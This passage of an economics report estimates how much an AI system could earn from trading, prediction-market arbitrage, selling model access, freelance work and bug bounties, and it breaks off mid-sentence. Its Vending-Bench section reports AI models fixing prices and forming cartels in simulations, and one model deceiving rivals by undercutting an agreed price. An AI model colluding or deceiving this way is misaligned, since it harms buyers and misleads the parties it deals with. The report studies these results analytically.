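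Researchers still disagree about the cause of the square-root law. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from the near-unpredictability of price changes, which arises because other traders quickly exploit any pattern that a large order creates. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), of the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, doubt this in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*. They object that other traders would have to recognize which anonymous trades came from the same source, and they think a mechanical explanation based on the volumes that have to change hands is more likely. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports them with an experiment on Tokyo data. Randomly shuffling the traders' identities produced artificial metaorders that had the same impact as real ones, although nobody had planned them.

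The more important finding for a trader's income is that trading more slowly does little to reduce an order's effect on the price. Bouchaud and his co-authors compare two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1 percent of market volume while it runs and the other 1 percent. The first takes ten times as long, but both move the price by about the same amount.

### The most profitable order

Let g be the gain that the trader expects before price impact, as a fraction of the order. If the trader pays the full impact on the whole order,

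profit = Q·(g − c·√(Q/V))

Profit is highest where its derivative with respect to Q is zero:

g − (3/2)·c·√(Q/V) = 0, so √(Q/V) = 2g/(3c)

At that point price impact takes two thirds of the expected gain, and the profit is 4g³V/(27c²).

Suppose a stock has a daily volume of $100 million, c is 2 percent, and the trader expects a gain of 0.3 percent. Then √(Q/V) is 0.1, and the best order is 1 percent of the daily volume.

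| Order | Price impact | Gain left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $500 |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $2.25 million | 0.3% | 0% | $0 |
| $4 million | 0.4% | −0.1% | −$4,000 |

A trader who found one such opportunity in this stock on each of 250 trading days would make $250,000 a year. In a market with $10 billion of daily volume, the same forecast would be worth $25 million a year, because the maximum profit is proportional to volume.

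The formula simplifies the cost of impact. The early parts of a metaorder cost less than the last, so a buyer pays on average only about two thirds of the final impact. But the trader usually has to sell to collect the profit, which pushes the price down. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order in the example is about $560,000 and earns about $560.

The value of c matters even more, because profit is inversely proportional to its square. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 times daily volatility across stocks, which would raise the $1,000 estimate to about $1,400. Vasaikar's corrected estimate for Apple is only 0.34, which would raise it to about $8,700. The $1,000 is therefore only a rough guide, even if the square-root relationship is right.

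Extra copies of the AI don't help if they all act on the same forecast. *Co-impact* found that when several investors trade in the same direction, the law applies to their combined order. Ten copies that each bought $1 million would push the price up by 0.63 percent and together lose about $33,000. Rivals' purchases also raise the price, so if rivals with the same forecast have already bought $2.25 million, no profit is left for a newcomer.

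### What a better forecast adds

An AI might forecast prices better than today's traders, which would give it a larger g. The maximum profit grows with the cube of g, so this would raise the ceiling a lot. If the expected gain doubles to 0.6 percent, the best order rises to $4 million and the profit to $8,000. At a gain of 0.95 percent, the best order is $10 million and earns about $32,000. That order is a tenth of the daily volume, and the law is not well supported for larger orders.

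The size of g is also limited, because nobody can gain more from a price change than the change itself. If daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the average change, up or down, is about 1.6 percent. A trader who knew every day's change in advance and always traded $10 million in the right direction would lose 0.63 percent to price impact and keep about 0.96 percent, or $96,000 a day and $24 million a year. Perfect foresight of this stock's daily changes would be worth about a hundred times as much as the modest forecast in the example, but still far less than $1 billion a year.

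Maximum profit may also grow more slowly than the cube of g. Bonart argues that impact is closer to proportional to order size when a trader has strong information about the near future, and he cites measurements that fit this. With proportional impact, doubling g would quadruple the maximum profit instead of multiplying it by eight.

### The Medallion fund

A trader can also make modest forecasts in many markets at once. The most successful example is probably the Medallion fund, run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) reports that Medallion has returned 66.1 percent a year since 1988 before fees and 39.9 percent after them. The fund charges 5 percent of the money invested and 44 percent of the profits. At those rates, a 66.1 percent return would leave investors about 34 percent, so the fees were probably lower in some years. All figures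 for Medallion's returns and fees are second-hand because the fund is private and discloses little.

Financial Advisor put the fund's size at $10 billion several years ago. A 66 percent return on that would be $6.6 billion a year, after trading costs but before investors' fees. investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020) gives total gains of $100 billion, or about $3 billion a year over the fund's first 32 years. Gains in later years must have been well above that average, since the fund started small.

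Renaissance could have earned far more if it had been able to make the same returns on any amount of money. A fund that started with $10 million and grew by 39.9 percent a year for 30 years, paying nothing out, would hold about $237 billion. Medallion has stayed much smaller, so most of its gains must have left the fund as fees and payouts to investors. It has also turned away outside money. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* says it closed to outsiders in 2005, while LeoDex's *D.E. Shaw closes hedge funds to new capital, caps redemptions* gives 1993. Both may be right if the fund stopped accepting new investors in 1993 and paid out the remaining ones in 2005.

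LeoDex explains that a fund that puts too much money behind the same forecasts competes with itself. D.E. Shaw, another large firm that trades with mathematical models, used to return profits to its investors for this reason, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025*. It has since stopped, which suggests that its managers see room for more money, at least for now.

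Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which have done much worse than Medallion. Two of them lost 17 and 13 percent in March 2020. These funds use different strategies from Medallion, so the comparison is loose, but if Medallion's methods worked on unlimited sums, the firm would have little reason to offer outsiders anything else.

The square-root law is consistent with both the limit on the fund's size and its profits of billions of dollars. With the g and c of the earlier example, one forecast a day in a market with $1 billion of daily volume is worth $2.5 million a year, so earning $6.6 billion would take about 2,600 such markets. Renaissance doesn't say how many markets it trades in, but WhaleWisdom's *RENAISSANCE TECHNOLOGIES LLC* describes Medallion as trading securities, futures and derivatives, which together include many thousands of markets. Each counts as a separate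 niche with its own ceiling. Most trading firms have never come close to Medallion's results, and a new AI trader would also have to compete with Medallion.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, is much shallower than the markets where Medallion trades. Users buy Yes or No shares in an outcome, and a share pays $1 if it is right. If a match can end in three ways and the three Yes shares cost 40, 30 and 25 cents, someone who buys all three pays 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. This is arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices that requires no forecast.

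Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could link 86 million orders to individual accounts. They dropped orders below $2 and grouped each account's trades within the same 950 blocks, a period of between half an hour and an hour. When an account had bought a complete set of outcomes for less than its guaranteed payout, they counted the difference as profit.

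About $29 million came from events with several possible outcomes, and $10.6 million from buying or selling both Yes and No on a single question. The ten most profitable accounts made $8.2 million, or 21 percent of the total. The top account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 each. One person can have several accounts, so the profits may have been more concentrated than this.

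Arbitrage between logically related markets, where an AI's reasoning might seem most useful, brought in only about $95,000. The researchers had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. It flagged 1,576 pairs as related, but after further checks only 13 offered this kind of arbitrage. A current model would make fewer mistakes and might find pairs this one missed, but the mispricings the researchers found mostly appeared when there was little to buy.

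The $39.6 million probably overstates risk-free profit. Someone who buys Yes now and No half an hour later takes a risk in between, and any profit may be luck. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used much stricter rules. They counted complete sets only if a trader had assembled them within ten minutes, and for another method, called conversion, they allowed about ten seconds. For the same year they found $291,424. They left out trades on single questions, so the fair comparison is with the $29 million, of which their figure is 1 percent. Their rules may miss some real arbitrage by slower traders, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

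Polymarket's conversion feature lets traders collect some of these profits before the event is decided. In a three-way match, a No share on the home team and a No share on the away team together pay the same as $1 plus a Yes share on a draw. Polymarket will exchange the two No shares for the dollar and the Yes share at any time, but it won't do the reverse. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and Matthes's team counted 36 mispricings in the direction that traders can convert and 2,098 in the other. Traders seem to remove the convertible mispricings quickly and leave many of the others, because collecting profits from those ties up money until the event is over.

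Even when a mispricing appears, traders may be able to buy very little at that price. Betting on games in the NBA, the US basketball league, came to $890 million on Polymarket in 2025. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked the order books of 173 games every few seconds in February and March 2026. They found only seven usable opportunities within single markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader who put at most $100 into each would have made $210 in total. Opportunities across two related markets were more common, with 290 episodes and a median return of 1.01 percent. But in 77 percent of these episodes, a trader could buy an average of only 14.8 shares, which would earn about 15 cents at the median return. The researchers looked only at the best price in each book and could have missed very brief openings, so these totals are low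 estimates.

Competition has also reduced the profit per trade. The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents from late 2024 through 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026, according to Gebele and colleagues. At 8 cents each, a trader would need 12.5 million conversions to make $1 million a year.

Polymarket charged no fee per trade during the year Saguillo's team studied, but the later study subtracts trading fees when looking for mispricings in the 2026 order books. A fee of 1 percent of the purchase price would take almost all of the median return on the NBA opportunities. Speed has also become more important. Protos' *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants* reports that in February 2026, traders noticed that Polymarket had removed a half-second delay on orders that execute immediately in its short-term bitcoin markets. The delay had given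 traders with standing offers time to change their prices, and without it the fastest trader has the advantage. Several equally fast AI traders would mostly take these small profits from one another.

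## Selling AI models to businesses and consumers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). At that rate, the two companies would gross about $108 billion a year from selling access to AI. That is more than twenty times what buyers spend on Upwork and Fiverr together. The Medallion fund, by comparison, makes perhaps $6.6 billion a year from trading.

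Both companies prefer to quote annualized revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two (Reuters column, quoted in Willison 2026).

| Date | Company | Annualized revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | about $9 billion | company statement |
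| Late May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion | company statement |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | over $65 billion | one source, speaking to Reuters |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | about $81 billion | company filing |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | press reports of what OpenAI told investors |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | press report |

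Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives the first two figures, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the October figure. The $70 billion for OpenAI comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and later reports have superseded it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower figure partly to different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the latest figure.

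The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If those proportions still hold, subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's $81 billion to about $75 billion, so the accounting difference explains little of its lead.

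All of this is income before costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. These losses include the cost of developing new models, so they don't show that serving customers is unprofitable. But neither company has yet shown that a seller can keep much of its revenue as profit.

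### Falling prices and growing bills

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching older models' scores on six benchmarks fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were recent, so Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

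A seller who never improved its model would therefore have to sell several times as much every year to keep its income steady. Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided this by replacing their models with better ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Sellers there charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The price of GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price buyers paid stayed fairly stable through 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2 to $4 per million written.

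Buyers used the savings to switch to more capable models. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a capability index during 2025. New models with private weights usually cost about the same as the models they replaced.

Customers who were already paying Anthropic in September 2025 were also spending about nine times as much a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. The market may be so large mainly because general AI models have so many uses. A small firm needs a new logo only every few years, but it can use a general model for almost anything its staff do at a computer. The budget available for such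 a model is therefore closer to the firm's payroll than to its spending on freelancers or apps.

### Would lower prices alone enlarge the market?

A price cut raises total spending on AI only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. The table shows what a tenfold price cut would do if elasticity stayed constant.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | −68% |
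| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 13 times as many | +29% |
| 1.42 | 26 times as many | +163% |

Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.11. A simple comparison of prices and sales gave only 0.55, which is misleading because better models both cost more and attract more buyers. The researchers therefore studied open models, whose weights anyone can download and which several companies often sell at different prices. They compared each company's sales of the same model as prices changed from day to day, so differences between models couldn't distort the result.

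This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch sellers, not how much the whole market grows. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 units of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 units from the other nine. Its elasticity is about 1.1, but buyers still use 1,000 units in total. If all ten had cut their prices by 10 percent, none would have gained customers and total spending would have fallen by 10 percent.

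Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially smaller than their estimate, which would probably put it below 1 in the short run. Some of the switching may also be automatic, since OpenRouter can choose a seller for the buyer, taking price into account. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, according to *AI Premium* by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu. Elasticity may be higher over several years, because firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

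The 1.42 figure comes from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which halved the price in a simulated market. It follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real buyers.

If short-run elasticity is below 1, price cuts can't explain why spending grew so much. Better models and new products, such as coding agents, must have made buyers willing to pay for more AI at any given price. Today's revenue is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, because a better model could raise the ceiling again and a seller that fell behind would lose customers quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year.

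### One product, many niches

Access to a general AI model is one product, but it covers many niches by the definition used for logo design, because it serves many sets of buyers through several channels. OpenRouter's data give a rough breakdown by use. Programmers choose models close to the most capable available, while people who want translations mostly use much weaker ones. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimization and $0.17 for translation. Different companies' models lead in different uses, and sales are more concentrated within most uses than in the market as a whole.

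The customers differ even more in size. Sacra estimates that customers who spent at least $100,000 brought Anthropic $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026, or 74 percent of its total income.

| Anthropic's customers | Number | Income over the year | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 each | over 11,900 | $26.1 billion | about $2.2 million |
| Smaller customers | about 40 million | about $9.2 billion | about $230 |

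Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). They spent an average of about $1.7 billion each, so at least one spent more in those nine months than all of Fiverr's buyers spend in a year.

OpenAI depends more on individuals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. But businesses now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue. The company also sells advertising in ChatGPT, and in August those sales were on course for $1 billion a year.

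Dividing the market this way weakens the counterexample but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's $81 billion is the sum of many niches, but some of them must be very large. In 2025, when the company's total revenue was only $4.6 billion, subscriptions brought in $789 million. If a tenth of the $26.1 billion from large customers came from one use sold through one channel, that niche would gross $2.6 billion a year. Entering another niche is also unusually cheap, because the same model can write code for a bank and answer questions for a student, whereas a new app needs its own design and testing.

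### Demand limits and supply limits

Unlike a freelance seller with a thousand copies, which runs out of customers, a company that sells AI models may run out of computers first, because running copies is the service its customers buy. Its income then can't exceed the number of tokens its computers can process times the price per token, even if more customers want to buy. Adding computers raises this supply limit but not the demand ceiling.

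The effect of new capacity depends on whether supply or demand limits sales. If supply is the limit, a seller that adds 10 percent more computers can sell 10 percent more at the same price. If demand is the limit, the seller has to lower its price or leave the new computers idle.

Supply seems to have had a large effect on AI sales in 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that computing capacity is a bottleneck, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. By a rough calculation from published figures, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined quarterly revenue grew five- to sixfold over about the same period. Sales would rise in step with capacity if supply were the limit, but companies also build more capacity when they expect more demand.

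There are signs of a demand limit too, at least for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes OpenAI's price cuts as aggressive, and a seller with no spare capacity has little reason to cut prices unless its costs have fallen. OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and its quarterly results fell nearly 20 percent short of its projections. But rivals may have taken the customers OpenAI expected.

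The ceiling for the whole market is unknown because nobody has yet had enough computers to find out how much buyers would take. For a single seller that replaced both companies, it is at least $131 billion a year at today's prices, the sum of the two companies' latest annualized figures.

### An AI without a legal owner

An AI system that no person or company owned would have trouble reaching this market. It couldn't sign a contract in its own name, and a bank that sends customers' data to a model will usually want a supplier it can hold responsible. Most of Anthropic's large customers are the kind of buyer that would insist on such a supplier. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic.

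Buyers on OpenRouter may be paying more for models they trust. Open models there cost about 90 percent less than private ones with similar benchmark scores, but they handled about 25 percent of tokens in December 2025, down from 45 percent in August. At a tenth of the price per token, a 25 percent share of use would be about 3 percent of spending. Demirer and colleagues suggest weaker brands, privacy concerns and poorer customer support as possible reasons. They also note that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

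Computing capacity would be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. Suppliers want commitments years ahead, and the company's latest filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Suppliers accept such commitments because they can sue the company. They couldn't sue an ownerless AI, so it would probably have to pay in advance.

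PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. An AI that did equally well with $1 million of computing would gross $1.7 million, however large the market was. To gross $1 billion a year, it would need nearly $600 million of computing. Serving customers alone would cost less, since Anthropic's spending includes training, but an unknown seller couldn't charge Anthropic's prices.

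### Selling through others

The AI could leave contracts and customers to an established company, which would want a share of the income. The 16 cents per dollar that Amazon and Google keep from Anthropic's sales is a reasonable guide to that share. If computing took another 55 cents, 29 cents would remain for everything else, including developing the next model. The company would also hold the money, and an AI with no legal standing couldn't sue for its part.

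An AI could avoid the cost of developing a model by running an open one, but its competitors can do the same. More than 20 companies sell access to some of the same open models, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Suppose computing takes 80 cents of each dollar of sales and a marketplace takes 5.5 cents, leaving 14.5 cents. If competition lowers the price by 10 percent, about 5 cents remain. The AI's customers would also tend to be less profitable. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a market model in which buyers who gain little from AI move to cheap open models, while those who gain most stay with premium ones.

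Reselling other companies' models takes almost no computing, because the reseller only passes requests on. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) explains that a reseller can't buy tokens while they are cheap and sell them later, because the model uses them up in answering a request. Developers of private models also usually require other sellers to match their prices. The reseller's income is therefore mostly a commission.

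OpenRouter charges 5.5 percent on the credits customers buy. It handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. At $1 to $4 per million tokens, customers would have spent between $100 million and $400 million, and OpenRouter's commission would have been between $5.5 million and $22 million, before its own costs. To earn $1 billion a year at that rate, a reseller would have to handle about $18 billion of sales, or 14 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue. It could charge more by building a product on top of the models, but then it would need to find users, as any app developer does.

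## Whether many parallel copies multiply income

One copy of an AI system that completed a $200 project on Upwork every day would gross $73,000 a year. The table compares what more copies would gross at the same price with the $3.9 billion that Upwork's clients spend each year.

| Copies | Gross income a year | Share of spending on Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $73,000 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | $73 million | 2% |
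| 10,000 | $730 million | 19% |
| 100,000 | $7.3 billion | 187% |

Income could grow nearly in proportion to the number of copies up to about 1,000, unless Upwork's limit of one account per person stopped it first. The copies would have to spread over many kinds of work, because the $73 million a year they would earn at $200 a day each is more than clients spend in the average one of Upwork's 64 domains. If the operator made 19 percent of all sales and the price elasticity of demand were 1, one more job would add only 81 percent of its price to the operator's income, assuming rivals didn't change their output. A hundred thousand copies couldn't all find work at $200 a day, since that would take nearly twice as much as all clients spend.

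### Copies that compete with one another

Beyond that range, income depends on who decides how much each copy sells. If each copy tries to maximize its own income, the copies sell more than a single operator would want. Each copy's extra sales lower the price for all of them, but like any small seller, it bears little of that loss itself. Cournot modeled this in his 1838 book, starting with two owners of identical mineral springs. In his model, each seller chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given the quantities the others have chosen.

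Let the price be p = a − bQ, where Q is the total number of jobs, and let each job cost c to do. A seller who does q of the jobs earns q(a − bQ − c). If the others' quantities stay fixed, this is highest when

a − c − bQ − bq = 0

With n identical sellers, Q equals nq, so each does (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) jobs, and their combined profit is

total profit = [n/(n + 1)²]·(a − c)²/b

The fraction n/(n + 1)² is 0.25 for one seller, 0.083 for ten and 0.0098 for a hundred. The next table applies this fraction to the niche from the start of the report, where the price is 100 − 0.01Q dollars. Here jobs cost nothing to do, and each copy can do any number of them.

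| Copies deciding separately | Jobs a year | Price per job | Combined income | Income per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $50.00 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 6,667 | $33.33 | $222,000 | $111,000 |
| 10 | 9,091 | $9.09 | $83,000 | $8,300 |
| 100 | 9,901 | $0.99 | $9,800 | $98 |

A hundred copies together earn about 4 percent of what one copy would earn alone. Competition on price can reduce earnings further. If buyers always choose the cheapest of identical offers, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost.

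Copies of one AI can avoid this if they share a purpose or their operator coordinates them. Together they can do 5,000 jobs at $50 each, which restores the $250,000 income but can't increase it. Fifty copies doing 100 jobs a year each are still enough, so the other 950 of a thousand must stand idle or enter another niche. The operator also controls only its own copies. Another company that rents the same model is a competitor, and competition law generally forbids the two companies from fixing prices together.

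### Price wars between vending machines

Experiments with AI agents that run simulated businesses give some idea of how they behave when they share a market. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a test in which a model runs a vending machine, partly because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. In the Arena variant, several models run machines at the same location, and Andon Labs scores each on its own balance.

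Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models did in both settings. Each model ran alone six times, and the three then played four Arena games together.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

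Together, the three machines finished with 22 percent less at a shared location than at separate ones, but still with 2.3 times the average for one machine alone. In Cournot's model, three sellers in one market would earn less between them than a single seller. Competition in the simulation therefore reduced earnings much less than the model predicts, perhaps because the machines sold different products or a shared location had more customers. The sample is also small, at four games between models from three companies, and identical copies might compete harder because they would tend to stock the same drinks.

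Some models tried to avoid price wars by agreeing on prices. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 suggested or took part in price-fixing in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered price-fixing about thirty times but rejected it each time. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Models from the same developer can evidently differ a lot in how readily they coordinate.

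Such agreements are also fragile. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately cut its price to $2.14. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to win its rivals' customers. That makes sense for an agent scored individually. Copies with a shared score would have no reason to undercut each other, but the Arena doesn't test that case.

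### Bug bounties pay only once

In some niches, extra copies can add no income even if the price never falls. For example, organizations pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws in their software, but usually only for the first report of each flaw. Under that rule, a thousand copies that find the same flaw earn one bounty between them.

Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws that an AI could find, each worth $1,000, and one copy finds a tenth of them. If m copies search independently, they will find 1,000 × (1 − 0.9^m) different flaws on average. If they all search the same way and find the same flaws, the total stays at 100.

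| Copies | Reports | Different flaws, independent searches | Different flaws, identical searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 651 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Even if the copies search independently, going from 10 copies to 100 raises gross income only from $651,000 to $1 million, and 9,000 of the 100 copies' 10,000 reports are duplicates. An operator can remove duplicates before submitting the reports, which saves the buyers time but doesn't earn any more bounties.

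In 2025 XBOW, an AI system that tests software for security flaws, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large platform for bug bounties, and later first place worldwide. *The Road to Top 1*, by the company behind XBOW, says the system had sent nearly 1,060 reports. Of these, 208, or about 20 percent, were duplicates, and another 209 were classed as "informative". Organizations had fixed 130 flaws and accepted 303 more, mostly in disclosure programmes, which typically pay nothing. The company claims that the organizations confirmed every report as a real security issue, but this is inconsistent with its own counts.

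HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gives an average bounty of $1,090. At that rate, the 130 fixed flaws would have earned about $142,000 gross, and all 433 accepted reports about $472,000. The net figure would be lower because staff reviewed every finding before XBOW submitted it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. XBOW could lead the ranking even though its 433 accepted reports equal only about half a percent of the 84,900 valid reports that HackerOne counted in a year.

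After reaching first place, the company shifted from competing on the leaderboard to selling its system. Waisman (2025) explains in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system is most useful before software is deployed. The limited size of the bounty market would also have been a good reason to shift. HackerOne (2026) reports $89.1 million in bounties from July 2025 to June 2026. At current rates, that is the most a seller could have grossed from the platform, and only by being the first to report every flaw. It equals the income of about 1,200 copies that each do a $200 project every day.

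Most buyers spend little. Programmes paid $81 million in total the previous year, and the 100 largest accounted for $51 million of that, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. The average active programme paid almost $42,000, which implies that there were about 1,900 active programmes and that those outside the top 100 averaged around $16,000.

### More reports than buyers can check

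Bug reports have increased much faster than the bounties paid for them. In April 2026, HackerOne said that submissions had risen 76 percent in a year, to a record in March, and in June it put the increase at 92 percent. Bounties rose only 10 percent in the year to June. The periods don't match exactly, but the average payment per submission must have fallen considerably.

Bad reports don't fully explain the gap, since HackerOne says the share of findings it could confirm as exploitable held steady at about 25 percent. If so, confirmed findings should have grown as fast as submissions, but valid reports rose only 9 percent over the year. The surge may have come late in the year, or many of the new reports may still have been waiting for review. HackerOne also sells services for sorting and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem as urgent.

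Buyers seem to have too few staff to deal with reported flaws. Organizations cut their average time to resolve a report from 135 days to 62, but the number of valid reports still open rose by 131 percent between 2024 and 2026. Security managers told HackerOne that validating one critical finding takes an average of 30 hours. If staff time costs $100 an hour, validation costs $3,000 before the bounty or the repair. A buyer in this position gains little from another thousand reports, even if most are correct.

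Some buyers have stopped paying. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had offered bounties through HackerOne since April 2019. They ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to try to reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting". Sending a report can take almost no effort, but the maintainers still have to read it. Ending the rewards removes the incentive to send bad reports, but it also means that good ones earn nothing.

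Other buyers can pay someone to check reports for them. In April 2026, HackerOne launched a validation service to help companies identify the flaws that attackers could exploit. Such services may help an AI seller whose reports are consistently reliable, although they also take some of the buyer's security budget.

### Similar answers from the same model

Whether copies find different flaws, or write different novels, depends partly on how varied a model's output is. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by having 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar these were, with values near 1 meaning nearly the same.

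For 79 percent of model-request combinations, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. A sampling method designed to increase variety still left 61 percent of pairs above 0.8. The overlap included kinds of text that freelancers sell. Two models from different companies used several of the same phrases in a product description for phone cases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

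Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them weaker than they look. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers about phone cases have much in common, whoever writes them. With a more suitable comparison, only part of the effect remained. Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, in which metaphors for time fall into two groups, also didn't hold up, and prompting reliably made answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

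Similarity between copies matters much less when each copy has a different task. A thousand copies translating different contracts don't need to be original. Similarity does matter for bounties, for apps and novels that compete for the same audience, and for trading on forecasts. In those niches, an operator would have to give its copies different instructions, information or models, and the results on prompting suggest this can help.

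### Several copies on one job

Copies can work on the same job instead of competing for jobs. An operator with more copies than customers might use the spare ones to check work or look for a better solution, to try to win jobs that a single copy would fail. In most experiments on groups of AI agents, the benefit shrinks as the group grows.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) studied agents that vote on an answer or debate it. Adding agents brought diminishing returns whether they were alike or different, but groups of different agents could grow larger before more agents stopped helping. Variety helped reliably only among correct lines of reasoning.

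A formula from statistics shows why similar agents add so little. If n estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

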